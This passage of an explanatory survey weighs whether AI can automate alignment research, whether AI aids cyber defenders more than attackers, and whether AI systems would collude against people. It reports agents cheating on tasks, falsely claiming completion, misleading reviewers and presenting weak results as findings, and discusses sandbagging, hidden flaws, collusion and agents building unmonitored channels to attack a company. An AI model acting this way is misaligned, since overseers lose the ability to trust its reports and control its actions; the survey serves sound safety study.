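Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

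Both rejected it without hesitation, giving it overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they ruled those ideas out after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet even their own standard.

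Opus 4.8 did very well in Chen and colleagues' trial, where a score after every attempt showed whether it was getting closer. It did badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer and when to start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found nearly all the same faults, so the problem isn't unique to Claude. They plan to try newer models, which may do better. The study covered AI research in general, and parts of alignment research could be easier or harder.

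The agents had also asked AI reviewers for comments, and those reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But the agents responded badly, usually by adding a caveat and carrying on. So AI systems may be able to help people spot bad research before they can reliably do good research themselves.

### Honest systems can still be wrong

An AI system could mislead people about alignment without scheming. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the most likely path to disaster begins with research that looks good but is worthless. In his scenario, a company asks its AI systems how to align a superintelligence, and they produce a plausible answer. The company can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. So it assumes the answer is correct, builds the superintelligence, and discovers the error too late to fix it.

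Wentworth illustrates this with an AI-generated picture of baby peacocks with tiny fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell from the picture. He thinks people are in the same position with superintelligence. Asking the AI system to criticise its own proposal may not help, because an argument that satisfies the reviewers is much easier to find than a real solution.

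The experts in the Kirgis trial recognised bad work, but each had spent months on the exact question the agent was answering. Nobody has comparable experience of aligning a system far more capable than people.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why AI systems' mistakes could be harder to catch than human ones. Companies train models partly on people's approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. Models also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give away a secret test by naming its file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see the name. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

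Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that people initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and then run ten studies. An aligned model passes every study, and a scheming model has an even chance of passing each one. If the model passes all ten, and the studies are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000.

But suppose all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how models work. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and a scheming model would then pass every study, the probability of scheming is still about 9%. Another hundred studies of the same kind would hardly lower it. These numbers are invented, but automated research does face this problem, because copies of one model may write all the studies and share blind spots.

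In most sciences, people eventually find such mistakes when an experiment fails. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and Einstein's work led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way, because the experiment that reveals them could be the release of a dangerous system.

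Carlsmith is more hopeful. He says the helpers only need to be as good at alignment research as the best human experts. People already judge work at that level when they read one another's papers, and AI systems can help them by breaking an argument into smaller parts or debating it in front of them. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. They want AI systems to design drugs and plan business strategies, and they can't sell that work if nobody can tell whether it's good.

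He also sees limits to this reassurance. When a drug or business plan fails, people lose money but can try again. Companies may also automate AI research long before biology, in which case better ways of checking could arrive too late.

Even AI systems that can't solve alignment could do the easier job of producing strong evidence that nobody has solved it. One clear failure is enough to show that an alignment method doesn't work, so people can check this kind of evidence much more easily than a claim that a method will always work, which no number of successes can prove. Carlsmith considers such evidence valuable because it could persuade people to stop.

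### When the helpers hold back or mislead

Scheming helpers would make checking much harder. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager reviewing a programmer's code, who might catch every honest mistake and still miss a bug the programmer has carefully hidden. People rarely have to worry about this with human colleagues, because they have good reasons to think their colleagues are trying to help. They have much weaker reasons to think this about an AI system.

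A schemer could also deliberately do worse work than it's capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. Checking doesn't help much with this, because a reviewer who sees that a paper is mediocre can't tell whether the system could have written a better one.

It isn't obvious that schemers would hold back more in safety research than in capability research. Some researchers expect them to, because a falling score in capability research would expose them. But a misaligned system might hold back capability research too, out of worry that its successor will have different aims from its own. Carlsmith adds that an AI system that took over would probably have to solve its own alignment problem eventually.

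He sees three ways in which people might still get the research they need:

- Scheming might simply not arise in the systems that people want to use.
- It might arise, but people might detect it or train it away.
- People might get good research even out of schemers, by limiting what the systems can do and checking their work very strictly.

Carlsmith calls the last option "quite scary". It is close to the aim of AI control, a field that designs safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. Wentworth thinks this field deals with a small part of the danger, because he expects plausible nonsense to do more harm than sabotage. Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, replies that stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research would clearly lower the risk, and that this is enough to justify a substantial share of safety research. Both could be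 right, since preventing sabotage could be worth a lot of effort even if nonsense is the greater danger.

Current models misbehave in some of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which companies gave their own models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These figures are about coding, so they don't measure how often models sabotage safety research, where most tasks aren't impossible and the reasons for cheating may differ.

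Chen and colleagues studied an automated researcher doing safety research. Their AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In about two thirds of these cases, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The rest were more worrying because some involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

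This low rate counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal any plan to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so if the model doing the research had been scheming, the monitor might have been too.

The cheating also aimed to get a higher score, whereas sabotage would aim to make the research fail without anyone noticing. So the 2.4% is good evidence that current models sometimes break rules in safety research, but very weak evidence about how often they would deliberately hold back effort or sabotage the research.

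### Using checkable research to reach the rest

Carlsmith thinks people can start by automating the research that experiments can check, and use it to improve their methods for checking everything else before handing AI systems the hardest questions. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test whether it can be trusted on harder ones whose answers they can still check. That would give them some idea of how far to trust it on problems they can't check. The approach fails if the model is scheming and behaves differently once nobody can check its answers.

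In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI systems study how a weak model can best train a stronger one, to learn how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine automated researchers reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

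This is a very large difference on a problem that matters for superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the result in April. The methods worked less well in other settings than the score suggests, so the result is weaker evidence than it might seem that automated research can already go beyond what people can check. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

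The automated researchers also found ways to cheat that none of the human researchers had predicted, and they found new ones when the team tried to close the loopholes. So when a system scores well on this kind of problem, a person still has to find out how. Here, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have needed to invent them, as the argument from help requires. They expect this work to get harder if people reward AI systems only for results, because the systems may then arrive at methods that work for reasons nobody understands.

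So there is good evidence that AI systems can do trustworthy alignment research on failures that people can already measure, mostly in small models and in one case in a model close to the leading ones. The little evidence on research that needs judgement about what to try and when to give up suggests that agents can do the engineering but not yet the research. No trial so far could show whether AI systems can judge which methods will work on a much more capable system, because nobody has such a system to try them on.

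This supports one of Alexander's hopes much more than another. AI systems can already help engineers build up a set of fixes as each generation of models goes wrong, but they haven't shown that they can solve the alignment problem in a way that people could confirm. These fixes also don't protect against faults that scheming models keep hidden.

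## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

Even if nobody can confirm that a powerful AI system is aligned, people could still use AI to block the ways a hostile system might attack them. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander gives the example of AI systems warning people about a superpathogen early enough for vaccines to exist before an attack.

This scenario works only if the friendly AI systems identify the danger before a hostile one does, and people get the vaccine to almost everyone before an attack. The attacker may also have a choice of viruses, in which case a vaccine against one of them offers little protection.

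Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The balance depends largely on who gets the capability first, how fast a fix spreads, and whether an attacker needs to succeed only once. Computer security offers the best evidence so far, because AI models became very good at finding security flaws in 2026, and people have counted the ones that developers fixed and the ones that attackers exploited.

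### How much patching helps

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something harmful, such as steal data or take control of a computer. Developers fix it with a patch. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and a new AI model can find 80% of the flaws present at any time. If only attackers have the model, they find 800. If defenders have it first, they find 800 and might patch 60% of those, which leaves 520 flaws in the program. Attackers who then use the model find 80% of the 520, or 416.

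These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much defenders patch:

| Share of the 800 known flaws that defenders patch | Flaws left | Flaws that attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 |
| 12% | 904 | 723 |
| 60% | 520 | 416 |
| All | 200 | 160 |

If attackers need only one flaw, they can succeed in every row. Even if defenders patch every flaw they find, attackers can still use 160 of the 200 that defenders never found.

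That may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that the attackers' AI finds flaws the defenders' AI missed. If both sides use similar models, they may mostly find the same ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, which had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". This duplication is a good sign for defence, because patching a flaw that everyone's AI can find stops attackers from using it. An attacker with a better model would still have an advantage.

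Attackers also often need more than one serious flaw. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the Firefox browser runs each website in a sealed-off compartment called a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the code inside and at least one more to get out.

Layers like these make patching much more valuable. If an attacker has to get through three independent layers and has an 80% chance at each, the attack succeeds 51% of the time. Patching that lowers the chance at each layer to 50% cuts the attack's success rate to 12.5%.

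Engineers can also block a whole type of attack without finding every flaw that would allow it. Mozilla changed Firefox's design to block one way of escaping the sandbox. When it later used AI models to look for flaws, they tried that route many times and failed.

### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing in April to give defenders a head start. The company offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

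Mozilla's results are among the best documented. Using Mythos Preview, the company found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, 180 of which it rated high severity. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists) argues that defenders will eventually win against attackers. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could put months of expert work into finding a single flaw, while defenders had to protect the whole program. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Software has a finite number of flaws, so Mozilla thinks defenders can now find them all.

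By November, an OpenAI model had found 81 more flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026) reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier. Developers also keep adding new code. Mozilla warns that AI could write software too complicated for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear faster than AI can find them.

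Mozilla can pay its engineers, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) on which other programs depend. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 2 November it had a list of 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without an outside review, and knew of patches for 629.

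That's about 12% of the reported flaws, or roughly the second row of the table. In June the share was 6%, based on the figures in Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Maintainers are getting more done but still falling further behind, as the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose over the same months from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is harsher. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted only 217 public fixes in Anthropic's ledger of findings, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. His count of fixes is probably lower than Anthropic's partly because maintainers don't always announce fixes. By either count, developers have fixed a small share of what AI found.

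The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 45 reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers judged five to be real security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was wrong in a way that would have created the flaw it described if the maintainers had followed its advice. Curl's developers had already dealt with many AI-assisted reports that year, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find.

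Organisations fix flaws much faster in their own code, because they don't have to find a volunteer, explain the problem and wait. Anthropic says that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some open-source maintainers, by contrast, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

### Attackers can learn from the fixes

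A published patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated.

AI has made it much faster to turn a disclosed flaw into a working attack. The Atlantic Council article describes a test by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview did this for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, for about $2,000 each. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites an estimate by the security vendor Tuskira that, for companies that use open-source software, three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a patch running on their own systems. Some of that delay is reasonable, because a hasty patch can break software that people rely on.

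Defenders' head start doesn't last long either. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave the published changes to Firefox's code to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In a controlled setting, the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser from September and October, each in two days or less. Learning from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so the test doesn't show that the model had caught up with Mythos Preview. But a company can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

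Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google figures showing that attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google thinks most of the increase came from flaws that were already public, and that AI may have helped attackers use them sooner. In one case, an AI agent working for defenders found a serious flaw in remote-access software. Attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

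The number of zero-days rose less, from eight a month in 2025 to 11. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 in August alone, but one bad month could be chance. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack program that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

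Attackers have become more active in 2026, but they haven't overwhelmed defenders. Google saw them exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, though it can't see every attack. Nobody knows how much of the increase in attackers' activity is due to AI. The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of danger. It doubled between January and August, but Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, point out that companies don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves. Mozilla has also started to list separately some flaws that it used to group together, which raises its count.

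This evidence suggests that defenders would gain more from installing patches sooner than from finding more flaws. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September. In July the US government launched a programme to coordinate patching flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

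### Simulated attacks

Besides finding a flaw, an attacker who wants to break into an organisation usually has to get into one computer, steal passwords, move to other machines and avoid being noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out long attacks like this on simulated networks. According to Anthropic's account of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the institute also confirmed the model could carry out such attacks without human help.

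OpenAI's claims about its GPT-6 Cyber model suggest that it could help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI says the model found 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes for them. It also says the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of Linux and built 948 working attacks that gave it more control over a computer than it should have had, a success rate of about 55%.

The institute's simulations are better evidence about attacks than a count of flaws, because a model has to combine several skills to complete a simulation. But they can't show how often the model would succeed against a real organisation that was using AI to defend itself.

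### Why a vaccine is slower than a patch

Software developers can copy a patch for almost nothing and send it to every user the same day. A vaccine takes longer because researchers have to test whether it is safe and effective, which means giving it to people and waiting. Manufacturers then have to produce enough of it, and health workers have to vaccinate people, some of whom may not want it.

In January 2020, Moderna had a design for its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An AI system that produced the same design instantly would have saved only days. AI could still help by choosing designs less likely to fail in trials, or by planning trials and factories better, but testing whether protection lasts a year would still take at least a year.

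Attackers have slow steps of their own. Alexander mentions an AI system that, within a few hours, designed many existing chemical weapons and some that might be worse. Making them would still have required equipment, materials and practical skill.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test how much AI helps with practical laboratory work in biology. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with access to AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

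This result is mildly reassuring about untrained attackers who use AI. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The novices used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A trained biologist might also benefit more from AI than a novice would, because the biologist can already do the practical work.

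If an attacker managed to make a superpathogen, the balance would probably favour attack more than it does in software. A contagious virus copies and spreads itself, but people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Attackers also don't need to run safety trials, and one release might be enough.

The warning Alexander describes could also help attackers. If AI systems tell people that a certain virus could become a superpathogen, anyone who hears the warning learns which virus to work on, much as a software patch shows where a flaw was. The warning would be hard to keep secret during a vaccine programme large enough to protect the world.

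Defences that work against many germs avoid this problem. Cleaner indoor air and good protective masks would slow the spread of many airborne viruses. They are more like Mozilla's redesign of Firefox than a patch for one flaw. People can build them before anyone identifies a particular threat, as Drexler proposed for defences in general.

### Human attackers and AI takeover

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. The attackers in Google's figures are mainly criminals and spies, and the trial by Hong and colleagues tested how much AI could help novices. Better defences against such people would save lives, but wouldn't necessarily make an AI takeover less likely. Protection against pandemics mostly lowers the risk from human attackers because, as Alexander noted, an AI system would gain little from a plague until robots could run the economy.

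Computer security matters more directly for takeover. A misaligned system might try to copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control, and patching those computers would block the system as well as it blocks a criminal. The simulated attacks are relevant because the AI system carried them out by itself. The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face is also relevant, because the attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents.

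But giving defenders early access to a model doesn't give them a head start over the model itself. Mythos Preview could find flaws in Firefox as soon as Anthropic had trained it, before Mozilla had patched any of the 271 flaws. If the model had been hostile and had escaped human control, defenders would have had to rely on the work of earlier models.

Firefox gives a rough idea of how much protection that would have been. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in one version of the browser after working with Anthropic and using Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions later, Mythos Preview helped find 271 more. Mozilla had also improved its search methods in the meantime, so the newer model doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the results are a problem for Alexander's hope that a world-killer won't have an overwhelming advantage over helpers that are only a little less intelligent, because a modest improvement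 in general ability may reveal many flaws that the previous model missed.

The AI systems that help defenders could themselves be scheming. A scheming model could report most of the flaws it finds and hide a few for later use, or suggest a patch that creates a new flaw. Curl's maintainers had only 45 reports to read, and they caught the harmful suggestion, which was presumably an honest mistake. Anthropic's list has tens of thousands of possible flaws that no outside firm has reviewed.

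Models from different companies can check one another's work. OpenAI's model found flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had searched the browser with Anthropic's models, and it could have found them whether the earlier models had missed or hidden them. A scheming model could therefore keep a flaw for its own use only if every other company's model also missed it or agreed to hide it.

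## Would AI systems combine against people?

Plots larger than hiding a security flaw would also depend on other systems keeping quiet. A system that can't take over alone would need partners, and each partner might refuse or tell people about the plan. The harder it is for AI systems to combine, the less likely step 3 of the takeover argument is.

Drexler thinks people can easily arrange things so that even superintelligent systems don't combine against them. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems would see that they all do better by combining, and would find a way to do it.

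### What counts as collusion

Collusion happens when two or more agents coordinate for their own benefit at the expense of others whom they were meant to serve, check or compete with. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a more exact definition. It compares two ways in which a whole group of agents could behave, a baseline π and an alternative π′. If U stands for how well an agent does, the alternative is "weakly collusive" when:

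- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and there are at least two colluders
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim, and there is at least one victim

It is "strongly collusive" if both ways of behaving are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

For example, suppose one AI system writes software for a company and another reviews it. These invented numbers show how well each of them does:

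| What happens | Programmer | Reviewer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer works honestly | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| The programmer takes a shortcut and the reviewer passes it | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The programmer takes a shortcut and the reviewer reports it | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Passing the shortcut is weakly collusive because both AI systems gain and the company loses. It is also strongly collusive because neither system would gain by backing out alone. But if the company raises the reviewer's payoff for reporting the shortcut from 2 to 5, the reviewer does better by defecting. A defector is a member or invited member of a collusive group who refuses to take part, undercuts the group or reports it. The deal is then only weakly collusive and much less likely to last. Foxabbott and colleagues studied three ways of changing a game to discourage collusion and found all three effective.

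Most people would expect collusion to involve a secret agreement, and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) includes secrecy in its definition. Foxabbott and colleagues require neither secrecy nor intention, because the victims suffer either way and it isn't clear that AI systems have intentions. But their definition is too broad. It would count two burglars as colluding if they robbed the same house in different weeks without knowing of each other, because both gain and the owner loses.

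Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, avoid this by requiring that the agents communicate, whether directly, through go-betweens or by watching what the others have done. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents would have behaved properly without the communication, but checking this means rerunning events with the messages removed, which often isn't possible. Since nobody knows whether language models have consistent preferences, Rose and colleagues don't rely on U and instead count an action as harmful if the people running the system regard it as harmful. They point out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't obviously better off afterwards, but Hugging Face was clearly a victim.

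Several other things can look like collusion:

| Case | Do the systems coordinate? | Do people lose by it? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI programmers divide up a task | Yes | No | Permitted cooperation |
| An AI reviewer passes another system's bad code in return for the same favour later | Yes | Yes | Collusion |
| A thousand copies of one model, with no contact, all leave the same flaw in their code | No, but they reason alike | Yes | Identical choices |
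| A thousand different models each exaggerate their own results | No | Yes | Separate misbehaviour |

These cases need different defences. Cutting off communication could stop the reviewer from trading favours, but it wouldn't affect the thousand copies. Honest critics could catch the models that exaggerate, because those models have no agreement with the critics. Systems that misbehave separately aren't colluding, though they can still do serious damage.

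Parties can collude just by watching one another's behaviour, without exchanging messages. This is called tacit collusion, and pricing programs have reached it in experiments.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) follows an earlier classification that lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as the core ways groups of AI systems fail. Efforts to prevent miscoordination and conflict may make collusion easier, because systems that cooperate smoothly on their assigned work already have much of what they would need to collude.

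### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, wanted people to be able to ask superintelligent systems about AI safety, even if they couldn't trust any one of them. An obvious method is to have some systems check the others' answers. The usual objection was that the checkers would collude with the systems they checked.

Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that people can control. He originally listed five, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, includes communication as a sixth:

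| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plot can succeed without everyone | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | A single decision that others mostly can't see |
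| Shared knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances, and know that the others do | Systems don't know important facts about their situation |

The effect of adding more AI systems depends mainly on how much one defector can disrupt a plot. Each extra system is another chance for the plot to fail if it needs all of them, but if it needs only a few, extra systems may just give the plotters more potential recruits. One critic of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because in a large circle it's harder to stop a rebel from gathering enough supporters for a coup. Adding AI systems therefore isn't enough unless people also give individual systems the power to ruin a plot, for example by letting any one AI reviewer stop a plan until a person has looked at it.

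The reviewer's best choice depends on how often it expects to work with the programmer. If they meet only once, the reviewer gets 5 for reporting the shortcut and 3 for passing it. But if they keep working together, a report ends the arrangement, and the reviewer gets only 2 in each later meeting. Passing the shortcuts then gives the reviewer a higher total if it expects more than three meetings on average and never knows which will be the last. Engineers could remove this incentive by pairing each programmer with a new reviewer every time, or by giving the systems no memory of earlier meetings.

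Shared knowledge is less obvious but could matter a lot. A system willing to join a plot may still hold back if it doesn't know whether other systems exist or would join too.

### Does ordinary engineering keep AI systems apart?

Drexler thinks these precautions would take very little extra effort, because good engineers would choose most of them anyway. Several competing systems produce better proposals than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Limiting the connections between the parts of a large system makes it easier to manage. A fixed model, which doesn't change from one task to the next, gives more consistent results. According to Drexler, such a model can't negotiate, or adapt its behaviour to another system's purposes.

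*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies this to large projects. If a city needed a flood barrier, several AI systems would compete to design it and criticise one another's designs. People would choose a design, with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents would then carry out small parts of the work while separate systems checked the budget and schedule. No single system would control the project from beginning to end, much as no single employee does in a large company.

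AI development since 2019 fits this only partly. Companies do use separate AI systems to write, review and monitor work. But agents are more useful if they can work for days, remember what they have done and talk to one another, and these abilities also make collusion easier. Using one excellent model for every role is also cheaper than training several. Chen and colleagues, for example, used the same model to do research and to check that research for cheating. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they share a lot of knowledge.

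Limits on communication can also fail. Rose and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to build their own unmonitored channels before they attacked Hugging Face.

Drexler answers such examples by saying he was arguing only against the view that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. A single arrangement that prevents collusion would refute that view, even if careless arrangements fail. He is right about the logic, and people who dismiss the whole approach because collusion seems inevitable may neglect something useful.

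But an estimate of AI risk has to account for the arrangements that companies are likely to use. One participant in the discussion thought that copies of a model were quite likely to collude and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. In that case, Drexler's argument would justify a much lower estimate if companies followed his advice than if they all used copies of the cheapest good model.

Drexler accepts that copies need special care. He says people should treat many copies of a model as a single source of information, so ten copies that agree are no more reassuring than one. He also suggests precautions that could work even with copies, such as withholding a shared clock so that they couldn't time a joint attack.

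### How likely is a plot to stay secret?

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander gives a more everyday reason to expect plots to fail. Even if millions of superhuman AI systems ran the world's infrastructure, they would have to discuss a revolt at great length, and people could notice. When people plot to kill others, he says, the FBI usually intercepts their messages. Most slave revolts have failed too, and the few that succeeded, such as Haiti's, mostly came after much else had gone wrong for the enslavers.

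These comparisons are a little too comforting. People hear more about the plots the police discovered than about those they missed. The FBI can also understand the messages it intercepts, whereas AI systems might hide a message in ordinary-looking text or communicate too quickly for anyone to follow. Still, a large revolt would need a lot of planning, and people could find any message the systems sent.

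The number of systems that know about a plot matters too. Suppose that each of n systems has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.99ⁿ. If the systems are all copies that make one shared choice, the probability is 0.99 however many there are:

| Systems that know of the plot | All decide independently | Copies of five models, one choice per model | Copies of one model, one shared choice |
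|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If a thousand AI systems decide independently whether to report a plot, even a 1% chance that each will report makes secrecy almost impossible. This protection depends on the number of separate decisions. If the thousand systems are copies of only five models, and copies of the same model all decide the same way, the plot stays secret 95% of the time. For an even chance of exposure, each of the five models would need about a 13% chance of reporting, compared with about 0.07% for each of a thousand independent systems.

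Real copies probably fall somewhere between these cases, because they work on different tasks and their answers vary by chance. If each copy separately has about a 1% chance of reporting a plot it hears of, a thousand copies could protect people almost as well as a thousand different models. If the 1% is instead the chance that this model is the kind that reports plots, more copies don't help. People could get some evidence of which is true by running saved copies through many versions of the same situation, as Drexler suggests, although a copy that recognises a test may behave differently.

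Different models might also share a reason to keep quiet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every highly capable system would prefer the plot to succeed and would never report it. Then the chance that the plot stays secret can't fall below 10%, even with a million systems. That is more than 2,000 times the 0.00004 chance for a thousand independent systems.

The plotters would also try to limit how many systems know. If 20 systems are enough to carry out a plot, they have no reason to tell the other 980, and should approach those most likely to agree. Even if a system reports the plot, people still have to believe it and be able to respond. Yudkowsky accepts that some group of 20 superintelligent systems could include a defector, but considers getting anything useful for humanity out of the defection a separate problem.

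### Why AI systems with different aims might still cooperate

Alexander doubts that AI systems would naturally take one another's side. He imagines a cake-making system that secretly wants sugar crystals meeting a steak-making system that secretly wants protein crystals. They could overthrow people together and turn half the Earth into sugar crystals and the other half into protein crystals. But the sugar system could also offer people half the Earth for their help against the steak system. It could even tell people what went wrong in its training in exchange for a million dollars to spend on sugar crystals.

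Alexander compares the two systems to communists and fascists, who both oppose today's governments but don't unite to take them over. People have muddled priorities and a complicated economy, so a system might find it easier to trade with them than with another system that cares about only one thing.

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in his exchange with Drexler. He considered a case with 20 entities much more intelligent than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it would be hubris for people to imagine they could make these entities choose the worse outcome. People might set up circumstances in which betrayal seemed the only sensible choice, but the entities might find an option that people had missed.

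They wouldn't need similar aims. Jacob Cannell, another participant in the discussion, argued that two systems that both wanted to rebuild the universe in different ways would be in a zero-sum game, in which anything one gains the other must lose. This is true if the only question is which of them wins, but people might also switch both of them off:

| Outcome | Value to the sugar system | Value to the protein system | Total |
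|---|---|---|---|
| The sugar system gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The protein system gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They defeat people, then toss a coin for everything | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 1 |
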